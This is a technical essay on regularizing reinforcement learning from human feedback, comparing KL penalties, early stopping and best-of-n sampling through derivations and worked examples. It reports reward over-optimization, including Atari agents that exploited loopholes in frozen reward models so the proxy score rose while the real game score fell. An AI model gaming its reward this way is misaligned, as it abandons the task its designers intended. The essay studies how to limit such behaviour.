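# Early stopping and best-of-n sampling as substitutes for an explicit KL penalty

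## Learned rewards, reference policies and three ways to limit optimization

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action or output, such as a written answer. Training changes those probabilities to raise the expected value of a reward function. For many tasks nobody can write that function down, so designers infer it from human demonstrations of the task (inverse reinforcement learning) or from human judgements about which of two outputs is better (the usual method in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). They then optimize a policy against the inferred function. If they optimize too far, the policy produces outputs that score well but that nobody wants.

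The standard safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Two simpler methods appear to serve the same purpose without a penalty. Designers can stop training early, or they can use best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n outputs from it and keeps the one with the highest score.

### The offline setting

These limits matter most when no new information arrives during training. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) define the offline setting as one where the learner has a fixed dataset of experience and cannot interact further with the environment. Their examples are recommendation systems and health applications, where a new policy can be deployed only rarely and after long testing. Offline inverse reinforcement learning is harder still because the learner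 must also infer the reward from the data. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) describes this task as learning from a finite set of demonstrations with no online interaction.

Maximum likelihood training on the fixed data (choosing the parameters that make the recorded behaviour most probable) gives a *reference policy*, π_ref, which imitates the demonstrations and is the starting point for optimization. Fitting a reward function to the data gives the *proxy reward*, the only score available to the optimizer. The *true reward* is what the designers want to maximize. The optimizer never has access to it, and offline the designers cannot measure it for a new policy either.

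A proxy reward is reliable mainly on inputs similar to its training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would prefer. They note that the model had limited capacity and was trained on a small amount of comparison data from a fairly narrow range of summaries. For example, on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the writers are not asking for advice, about two times in three their smaller reward model preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end. *CLARE* (2023), a method for offline inverse reinforcement learning, uses the term "reward extrapolation error" for the general problem that, away from the data, the learned reward may fail to explain the task and may misguide the agent.

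Optimization makes this worse than an ordinary prediction error. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training changes which responses the policy produces, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate. Training moves probability towards responses with high scores, and where the reward model is unreliable, these include responses it overestimates.

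### Over-optimization

*Over-optimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) produced a clear case in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games without showing the agents the game score. The reward came from a model fitted to comparisons between clips of play less than two seconds long. Some runs added comparisons that ranked expert demonstrations above the agent's own play. In most runs, a program that knew the real score made the comparisons. The agents did well as long as new comparisons kept arriving during training, and they beat pure imitation in most of the games.

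The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent exploited loopholes in the model, so predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply. The published training curves cover one run per game, so they give little evidence of how often this happens. But each frozen model had already trained a successful agent, so it is hard to dismiss them as simply bad models. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen feedback, because an annotator who is still giving feedback can mark down a loophole as soon as the agent starts using it. An offline learner has no such annotator and, unlike the Atari agents, can't keep playing the game.

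*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimized policy has truly improved on the proxy reward, but those gains no longer correspond to progress on the goal. The usual check for overfitting therefore doesn't detect over-optimization, because scoring new prompts with the same proxy reward would still show improvement.

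### KL divergence

To limit how far a policy moves, one needs a measure of distance from the reference policy. The usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities under the optimized policy π:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and an optimized policy gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The KL divergence of the optimized policy from the reference is 0.25·log(0.5) + 0.25·log(0.625) + 0.50·log(5) = −0.173 − 0.118 + 0.805 = 0.514 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The only positive term comes from answer C, whose probability rose from 0.10 to 0.50. Swapping the two policies gives 0.374, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance. The direction used here heavily penalizes outputs that the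 optimized policy often produces and the reference policy hardly ever did, which are also the outputs that the data are least informative about.

### The penalized objective

The explicit method builds this cost into the objective. With r for the proxy reward and a coefficient β > 0, the policy maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example of the KL penalty in language models, with the stated purpose of keeping the policy from moving too far from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. According to Lambert, it is still the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026.

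If the policy can take any form, the objective has an exact solution, the *tilted policy*:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·log Z. Substitute this into the objective, and the reference probabilities cancel, leaving β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_β). Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its best value, zero, when π equals π_β. It follows that no policy earns a higher expected proxy reward than π_β does without a larger KL divergence. Actual training only approximates this optimum. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, get close to it without training the policy, by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

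A large β keeps the policy near the reference, while with a small β the proxy reward mostly determines the policy. For example, answers A, B and C could have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 but true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, so that the proxy reward is too high only for C.

| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
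| 2 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.07 |

At first the tilt shifts probability away from A, which is bad, and much of it goes to B, which is good. Later it shifts probability from B to C. The true reward peaks near β = 1.24 and then falls toward zero, but the peak can't be identified from the proxy column.

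Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with human judges. They trained summarization policies at a range of values of β and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

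A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since multiplying r by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Learned rewards often have no natural scale. Ibarz and colleagues call the scale of their reward arbitrary and set the reward's standard deviation to 0.05, a value they picked by trial.

### Stopping early and sampling n times

In early stopping, the designers start from π_ref, optimize the proxy reward without a KL penalty, and stop after t steps. For language models, the optimizer is often PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the KL divergence from the initial policy grew steadily during such training, so limiting the number of steps also limits the divergence. How much the policy diverges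 per step depends on the optimizer and its settings. In some simple problems, a given t corresponds to a specific β.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from π_ref and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy. This procedure defines a new policy, whose KL divergence from π_ref is log n − (n−1)/n when ties in score are negligible. Because the selection depends only on the ranking of the outputs, rescaling the reward does not change the result if the order stays the same, which Stiennon and colleagues list as an advantage. The method needs more compute at inference, since every answer takes n generations.

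β, t and n are three *strength parameters*, and each traces out a family of policies. All three families start at π_ref, when β is infinite, t = 0 or n = 1. As β goes to zero or n grows without limit, all the probability ends up on the highest-scoring outputs that π_ref can produce. An unpenalized optimizer also approaches this limit as t increases, if it works well enough. Any differences between the methods that matter in practice occur at intermediate values of these parameters.

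### Two reward–KL curves

Researchers commonly compare the families by varying one strength parameter, recording the KL divergence and expected reward at each setting, and plotting reward against KL to get a *reward–KL curve*. Papers often call this curve a frontier and sometimes put another measure of quality on the vertical axis. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for instance, plots how often GPT-4, used as a judge, picks the policy's outputs over the dataset's own. The methods in that paper train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and still over-optimize.

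There are two curves, one for the proxy reward and one for the true reward. Designers can always plot the proxy curve, but the true curve requires human judges or a simulation. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. Its score, the *gold reward*, provides the labels for training smaller proxy models and is later used to evaluate the policies. The second curve then costs little to measure, but it measures agreement with another model.

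Two methods can have the same KL divergence and nearly the same proxy reward but different true rewards, so the true reward can't be inferred from the other two. In the three-answer example, best-of-2 picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.56 and 0.19, at a KL divergence of 0.137 nats (below the formula's 0.193 because of ties). A tilted policy with β of about 1.36 has the same divergence. The expected proxy reward is 0.94 for best-of-2 and 0.96 for the tilted policy, but the true rewards are 0.56 and 0.47. The tilted policy does worse because it favours C according to the size of its proxy score, which is wrong in this example, while best-of-2 uses only C's rank. With an accurate proxy, the tilted policy would have had the higher true reward, so the example doesn't show which method is better in general.

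Real policies can also match in proxy reward but differ in KL divergence from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues report, without publishing the data, that labellers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries with the same average proxy reward to be about equally good, even though the PPO policy had the higher divergence. Comparing the two methods at equal divergence would therefore have meant comparing different amounts of optimization.

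Are β, t and n interchangeable, so that for each setting of one, some setting of another gives the same policy, or at least the same true reward? If they are, designers can use whichever takes the least compute. A second question is whether designers can set any of them without seeing the true reward. The experiments above all rely on information that an offline designer lacks. Wu and colleagues chose their regularization strength by a grid search, running the trained policies in the real environments and keeping the value that scored best. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers, and Gao and colleagues had a gold model. Aouad and colleagues also use a gold model to find the best n, but they ask how large a KL divergence a given number of comparisons can support, which bears directly on the offline case.

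## The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling

Of the three strength parameters, n is the easiest to translate into KL divergence. The divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n for any proxy reward and reference policy, so a designer who picks n knows the maximum before sampling. For several years researchers treated this formula as the exact value, but it is exact only in a special case.

### Deriving the formula

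Since only the ranking matters, we can replace each output's score with its *reward quantile* u, the fraction of the reference policy's samples that score no higher. Suppose for now that scores vary continuously, so no two samples tie. The quantile of a random reference sample is then uniform between 0 and 1, since 10% of samples fall in the top 10%, 20% in the top 20%, and so on.

The winner's quantile is the largest of n independent uniform draws. It lies below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives its density, n·u^(n−1). The reference policy's density is 1 at every quantile, so the same expression is the ratio of the two policies' densities at an output y with quantile u(y):

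π_n(y) / π_ref(y) = n · u(y)^(n−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states this ratio for a general space of outputs. With n = 4, the best output becomes four times as likely, an output at the median becomes half as likely, and one at u = 0.1 becomes 250 times less likely. Outputs above a quantile of about 0.63 gain probability and the rest lose it.

The KL divergence is the expected logarithm of this ratio under the best-of-n policy:

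KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du

Integrating the last term by parts gives −1/n, because uⁿ·log u vanishes at both ends and leaves only −∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du. Hence

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | log n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Hilton and Gao, explains why the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n. Sampling from π_ref until a sample scores in the top 1/n gives a policy whose KL divergence from π_ref is exactly log n. Best-of-n is similar but less strict, since for large n its winner misses the top 1/n about 37% of the time. This lowers the divergence by (n−1)/n, which is always less than one nat.

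Doubling n adds less than 0.7 nats to the KL divergence, so it takes many samples to move far from the reference policy. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need roughly 60,000 samples per answer to reach 10 nats.

### From exact value to upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula without a derivation in a 2020 footnote and used it to calculate the divergences of ten best-of-n policies. These ranged from 1.2 nats at n = 8 to 5.2 nats at n = 512, while those of their PPO policies ranged from 1.8 to 19.0 nats. The formula gives the divergence from the distribution that was sampled. Here the samples came from the supervised model at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words more likely, so the best-of-n divergences are not measured from the model's unmodified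 distribution.

The 2022 post restricts the formula to distributions without point masses, where no single output has positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition because they generate text from a finite vocabulary, so every answer they can give has positive probability. For a short factual question, one answer may have most of the probability. Later work, including the experiments of Gao and colleagues, still used the formula for language models.

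Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for such models the formula is only an upper bound. Their argument starts from the exact probabilities. Let F be the probability that a reference sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If all outputs have different scores, best-of-n returns y when all n draws score no higher than y but not all of them score strictly lower:

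π_n(y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

On the quantile line, y now occupies an interval from F⁻ to F of width π_ref(y). The density ratio π_n(y)/π_ref(y) is the average of n·u^(n−1) over this interval. In the continuous case the ratio increases across the interval, while in the discrete case it is constant. Because x·log x is convex, replacing the varying ratio with its average lowers the KL divergence, so the continuous case gives the maximum.

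*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof, written in response to an earlier version of that one. It uses the data processing inequality, by which applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the KL divergence between them. It also covers infinite sets of outputs and rewards that give several outputs the same score. The proof also shows that the formula is exact if every output has a different score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function under π_ref.

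How far off can the formula be? Beirami and colleagues use an example with two equally likely outcomes, 0 and 1, where the reward prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence is therefore

KL = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) = −p·log p − (1−p)·log(1−p)

and it never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 4 the true value is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16 the true value has all but reached its limit, and the formula gives 1.84. From there the formula keeps growing without limit, although the policy hardly changes, since it already returns outcome 1 almost every time.

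The same happens whenever the reference policy has a single best output with probability p. As n grows, best-of-n ends up returning only that output, and the KL divergence tends to log(1/p). In the three-answer example of the previous section, C had a reference probability of 0.10, so the limit is 2.30 nats. Tied scores also cap the KL divergence that best-of-n can reach, as *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes. If the proxy reward is a pass/fail check that 20% of reference samples pass, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, for any n.

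### When the formula is accurate

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats if no output has a reference probability above δ. The gap is therefore small when n²δ is much less than one, which roughly means the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. For n = 64 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.008 nats, negligible next to the formula's value of 3.17 nats.

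This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With 1,000 equally likely outputs and n = 64, the chance of at least one repeat among the draws is 87%. The bound on the gap is then 8 nats, too large to be useful when the formula itself gives only 3.17, but the actual gap is about 0.0002 nats. Repeats among the losing outputs hardly matter. The formula fails when the winning output is so common that the n draws would usually contain several copies of it. In simulations with 10 to 10,000 equally likely outputs, Beirami and colleagues found that the divergence levelled off only when n came close to the number of outputs.

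For the remaining cases they propose an estimator. They treat the best output as a single block of probability ε and all the others as continuous, which gives

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)ⁿ] · log([1−(1−ε)ⁿ]/ε)

If ε is the reference probability of the best possible output, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. That output is usually unknown, so the estimator uses the reference probability of the output that best-of-n returned, and averages over several runs. For n = 64, a returned output with a reference probability of 0.01 gives 3.17 nats, the same as the formula to two decimals. A probability of 0.1 gives 2.29 nats, and 0.5 gives 0.69.

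The estimate never exceeds the formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this conjecture, but Beirami and colleagues have not proved it. The estimate can be noisy when some runs return a common output and others return a rare one.

They then compared the formula with the estimator on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, using four prompts they describe as cherry-picked. The reward was the log-likelihood of the response in one set of runs and its brevity in another. On prompts with little variety in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was loose even at n of about 20. Four chosen prompts don't show how common this is, but the theory predicts it for any question with one dominant answer, and for a control task in which the agent picks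 from a handful of discrete actions.

The policy is never further from the reference than the formula indicates, so the error is safe for a designer who wants to stay near the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues point out that published reward–KL curves based on the formula are also conservative, because they plot best-of-n at too high a divergence for a given reward, so its true curve is at least as good as the plotted one.

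### Other measures of the same policy

A policy can have a modest KL divergence and still make a few outputs far more likely than before, because KL divergence is an average. Best-of-n sampling limits this increase to a factor of n for any output. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the discrete density ratio as a sum of n products of F and F⁻, the probabilities that a sample from the original policy scores no higher than the output and strictly lower than it. Each product lies between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed n. They also show how to estimate the ratio by comparing scores alone, which helps when a model's provider does not reveal output probabilities.

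Mroueh extends the upper bound to a whole family of divergences. In each case the value for continuous scores is the maximum.

| Measure | Upper bound | n = 4 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 3.17 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | log[n²/(2n−1)] | 0.83 | 3.47 |
| Chi-squared divergence | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 31.3 |
| Forward KL divergence | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 58.8 |
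| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.92 |

The Rényi divergence has an order α that sets how heavily it weighs the outputs whose probability rose most. Its bound for best-of-n is

log[n^α / (α(n−1)+1)] / (α−1)

which approaches the KL formula as α goes to 1 and log n as α goes to infinity. All the Rényi bounds of order 1 and above therefore lie within one nat of each other.

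The chi-squared divergence grows much faster, because it averages the density ratio's square instead of its logarithm. Adding one to it gives the mean squared density ratio, n²/(2n−1), which is close to n/2 for large n. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* uses the inverse of this number as the relative effective sample size when evaluating best-of-n by reweighting samples from π_ref. By that measure, 1,000 reference samples carry about as much information about best-of-64 as 31 samples from the best-of-64 policy.

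Forward KL swaps the two policies and takes the average under π_ref. It grows almost in proportion to n, since most samples from π_ref are outputs that best-of-n almost never produces. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of outputs, so it can't exceed 1. For n = 64 it is 0.92, which makes best-of-64 almost a completely different policy by that measure, though its KL divergence is only 3.17 nats.

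Soft best-of-n lowers the divergence without reducing n by picking at random among the n candidates, with weights proportional to exp(λ·r). If the rewards lie between 0 and R, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds this divergence by log[n/(1+(n−1)·exp(−λR))]. For n = 64 and λR = 1, the bound is 0.97 nats.

The *win rate* is the probability that the policy's output scores above a fresh sample from π_ref, with ties counting half. For best-of-n it is at most n/(n+1). Suppose we take n+1 draws from π_ref, give n to best-of-n, and use the other as the comparison sample. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so the comparison sample wins with probability 1/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate falls short of n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)δ/2. In their two-outcome example it levels off at 0.75, because the reference policy also produces outcome 1 half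 the time, which results in a tie. All these win rates are measured with the proxy reward.

Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-n with drawing until a sample reaches a fixed reward threshold, which they call rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction w of reference samples reach the threshold, the KL divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. At the divergence of best-of-64, 3.17 nats, this gives a win rate of 0.979 against 0.985 for best-of-64. On the other hand, rewind-and-repeat needs only 24 draws on average. It is the better choice if compute is scarce, and best-of-n is better if the designers care most about staying near the reference policy. (How best-of-n compares with the tilted policy is a matter for a later section.)

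### Choosing once or at every step

So far, best-of-n has meant choosing among complete outputs. An agent in a control task can also choose at every step. It draws n candidate actions from π_ref, takes the one with the highest estimated value, observes the result and draws again. The two procedures have very different KL divergences from π_ref, though people might call both best-of-n.

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two policies' distributions over trajectories is the sum, over the steps, of the expected KL divergence between their action distributions given the history. The environment's responses add nothing, since they follow the same probabilities under both policies. When best-of-n sampling is applied at each step, each step can contribute up to log n − (n−1)/n nats. Best-of-4 at each of 100 actions can therefore give a total of up to 100 × 0.636, or about 64 nats, while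 drawing four whole trajectories and keeping the best gives at most 0.64 nats.

Choosing among four actions at each of 100 steps draws 400 actions in total, as does choosing among four whole trajectories of 100 steps. But choosing at every step can in effect search 4¹⁰⁰ combinations and make a particular trajectory up to 4¹⁰⁰ times as likely, while choosing among whole trajectories can make it at most four times as likely. To reach a KL divergence of 64 nats with a single choice, a designer would need about 10²⁸ trajectories. The strength of regularization therefore depends on both n and the number of choices per trajectory.

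The 64 nats are an upper bound, and the total is lower when actions are discrete. If every step offers two equally likely actions, the two-outcome calculation gives 0.46 nats per step and 46 in total. Steps where the reference policy nearly always takes the same action add almost nothing.

Choosing once is more cautious, but it isn't always possible. A language model can write four answers and discard three, but a robot can't undo trajectories it has carried out, so offline it would need a learned model of its environment to generate the candidates. Without such a model, the designers can only use step-by-step selection, which can permit a large divergence even when n is small.

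Blockwise best-of-n lies between the two. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) draw n fixed-length continuations, keep the highest-scoring one, and continue from there. Because the text is still unfinished, they train a separate scorer to predict the reward of the completed response. They report reaching the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples per choice. Users also wait less, since the first block is ready long before a full response would be.

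In blockwise best-of-n, a smaller n does not necessarily mean a smaller KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most the ordinary formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks. For a response of eight blocks, this upper bound is 7.7 nats for best-of-6 on each block, compared with 3.1 nats for best-of-60 on the whole response. Mudgal and colleagues restrict their comparisons to divergences below 10 nats because earlier work had found significant overfitting beyond that point.

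The KL divergence can be larger when a method chooses repeatedly during generation. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports approximate upper bounds of 2.87 nats for n = 2, 9.43 for n = 4, 18.11 for n = 8 and 27.73 for n = 16 for a method that chooses among blocks of 16 tokens. Each bound is about 15 times the value for a single choice.

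## The number of optimization steps as a regularization strength

Unlike n, the number of steps t does not by itself bound the KL divergence. In one idealized case, though, stopping after t steps yields exactly the same policy as a KL penalty. Real training differs from that case in several ways, each of which changes how strongly a given t regularizes the policy.

### Steps as an inverse penalty

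Suppose the policy can give any probability to any output, the proxy reward r stays fixed, and the optimizer can compute expected rewards exactly. Ordinary gradient ascent looks for the direction that raises expected reward fastest for a given change in the policy's parameters. *Natural policy gradient* looks for the direction that raises it fastest for a given change in the policy itself, measured by KL divergence. With step size η, each natural step moves from the current policy π_t to the one that maximizes

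E_π[r(y)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the penalized objective again, with π_t in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β. Its solution therefore has the same form as the tilted policy:

π_new(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η·r(y)) / Z

Every step multiplies an output's probability by exp(η·r(y)) and then rescales. After t steps from π_ref the factors have accumulated to

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(ηt·r(y))

which is the tilted policy with β = 1/(ηt). If the step size varies during training, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηt.

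The same update is also called multiplicative weights or exponentiated gradient descent. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* that early stopping and an explicit KL penalty follow identical paths when the loss is linear. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so it meets this condition.

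In the first section's example with answers A, B and C, a penalty of β = 0.5 corresponds to 20 steps at η = 0.1, and β = 0.25 corresponds to 40 steps. The true reward in that example peaks near β = 1.24, which corresponds to about 8 steps.

### Combining steps with a penalty

Many training runs use a penalty and also stop before they converge. A natural gradient step on the penalized objective adds

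η · [r(y) − β · log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y))]

to the log-probability of each output, up to a constant that the rescaling removes. At the start, log(π_t/π_ref) is zero. After that it is always some multiple m of the reward plus a constant, because each step adds only multiples of r. The multiplier follows the rule

m_new = (1 − ηβ)·m + η

Starting from m = 0, this produces the geometric series η·[1 + (1−ηβ) + (1−ηβ)² + …] with t terms, which sums to

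m = (1 − (1−ηβ)^t) / β

The policy after t penalized steps is therefore proportional to π_ref·exp(m·r). As β goes to zero, m approaches ηt, its value without the penalty. As t grows, m approaches 1/β, which gives the exact optimum of the penalized objective.

Take η = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The limit is then 5, which an unpenalized run reaches in 50 steps.

| Penalized steps | Multiplier m | Unpenalized steps to the same policy | β of the equivalent tilted policy |
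|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 9 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 32 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 43 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 4.91 | 49 | 0.20 |
| no limit | 5.00 | 50 | 0.20 |

The penalty has little effect in the first few steps, when there is almost no divergence to penalize, and takes on the order of 1/(ηβ) steps, here 50, to matter much. A run stopped well before then is much more strongly regularized than a converged run with the same β. With β = 0.2, the policy after 10 steps is the one that β = 1.09 would produce at convergence.

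In this idealized case, the penalty makes the policy move more slowly along the same path. Gao and colleagues found something close to this with PPO, where penalized and unpenalized runs had about the same gold reward at equal KL divergence. The penalty also limits how far the policy can go. Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps moves m from 4.34 to 4.91 with the penalty, and from 10 to 20 without it. A designer who is unsure when to stop therefore has more room for error with the penalty, provided that β is about right.

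The policy approaches the limit smoothly only if ηβ is below 1. At 1, the first step reaches the optimum. Between 1 and 2, the policy overshoots and oscillates around the optimum, and above 2 the oscillations grow. When ηβ is above 1, a penalized run can therefore pass through policies with a larger KL divergence than the penalized optimum.

### KL divergence grows with the square of the steps

Write s for ηt, or for m if there is a penalty. The KL divergence of the tilted policy is

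KL = s·E_s[r] − log Z(s)

where E_s is the expectation under the policy at s, and Z(s) is the expectation of exp(s·r) under the reference policy. The derivative of log Z(s) is E_s[r], and the derivative of E_s[r] is the variance of the reward at s. Differentiating the formula for KL therefore leaves only

dKL/ds = s · Var_s(r)

For small s the variance has barely changed from its value under π_ref, and integrating gives

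KL ≈ (ηt)² · Var(r) / 2

Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the KL divergence. The expected proxy reward rises by about ηt·Var(r), in proportion to the number of steps, so each additional nat of KL divergence adds less reward than the one before.

In the three-answer example, the reward has a variance of 0.44 under the reference policy. At η = 0.1, the approximation gives 0.055 nats after 5 steps (the exact value is 0.062) and 0.22 nats after 10 steps (exact value 0.26). By step 40 the approximation fails, giving 3.5 nats when the true divergence is 1.95 and the limit for this example is 2.30. Once most of the probability is on one answer, the reward has little variance left and further steps hardly change the policy.

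Gao and colleagues also report that the divergence grew roughly quadratically in unpenalized PPO runs on language models. They attribute this to each step starting from the policy produced by the previous one. With larger penalties, the divergence levelled off, as the formula for m predicts. Neither observation shows that PPO follows the idealized path, since any optimizer that keeps moving in a consistent direction will at first produce quadratic growth.

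The variance term matters when one policy answers many prompts. Natural gradient applies the same multiplier to every prompt, as a single β does, but the policy moves furthest on prompts where the reference policy's answers differ most in proxy score. An average KL of 5 nats can therefore include some prompts on which the policy has barely changed and others on which it has changed completely.

### Resetting the reference

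Some training methods keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Suppose each round runs to its optimum before the next begins. The first round ends at a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). The second uses that policy as its reference and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After i rounds the result is

π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(i·r(y)/β)

which is the optimum of a single run with penalty β/i. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each round is in effect one natural gradient step of size 1/β, so the number of rounds is simply a number of steps under another name.

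A KL penalty whose reference policy is reset each round does not limit how far the policy can move from its original starting point. Five rounds at β = 0.3 permit as much movement as a single run at β = 0.06, so reporting only β = 0.3 overstates how strong the regularization was.

The equivalence fails if the rounds stop before converging. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.2, three rounds of 100 steps reach a total multiplier of 3 × 4.34, or 13.0. A single converged run would need a β of 0.077 to match that, rather than the 0.2/3 = 0.067 implied by the equivalence. Without resets, the same 300 steps reach only 4.99. Real runs may also differ in ways this algebra can't capture. In a test by Ackermann and colleagues, the proxy reward with resets roughly matched that of the weaker fixed penalty, while the gold reward was clearly higher.

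Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) apply resets to offline control tasks in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their starting reference is the policy that collected the data. They prove that if the policy is a table of probabilities, each round produces a policy that does at least as well as its reference and gives no probability to any action to which the reference gave none. With enough rounds, the policy approaches the best one that uses only actions the data-collecting policy could take. This restriction on actions is a form of regularization that holds for any number of steps in the exact case, but it provides little protection if the reference gives every output some positive probability, as a language model does.

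These tasks also show a limit of the formula β = 1/(ηt). When actions have delayed consequences, the policy optimizes an estimate of an action's total future reward, and that estimate changes as later behaviour changes. The exponent is then a sum of different value functions, one for each round, instead of i copies of the same r, and in general no single β reproduces that sum. Retraining the reward model partway through causes the same problem.

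Hu and colleagues found that the plain version of their method often had problems with neural networks. They conjecture that each round takes too few gradient steps to reach its optimum, and that the resulting errors build up over rounds. To address this, they added back a penalty towards the original data-collecting policy, alongside the penalty towards the latest reference.

### The precedent in ridge regression

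Statisticians compared early stopping with explicit penalties long before RLHF. The standard example is least-squares regression. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. Early stopping instead starts the coefficients at zero, runs gradient descent with no penalty, and stops at time t, the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

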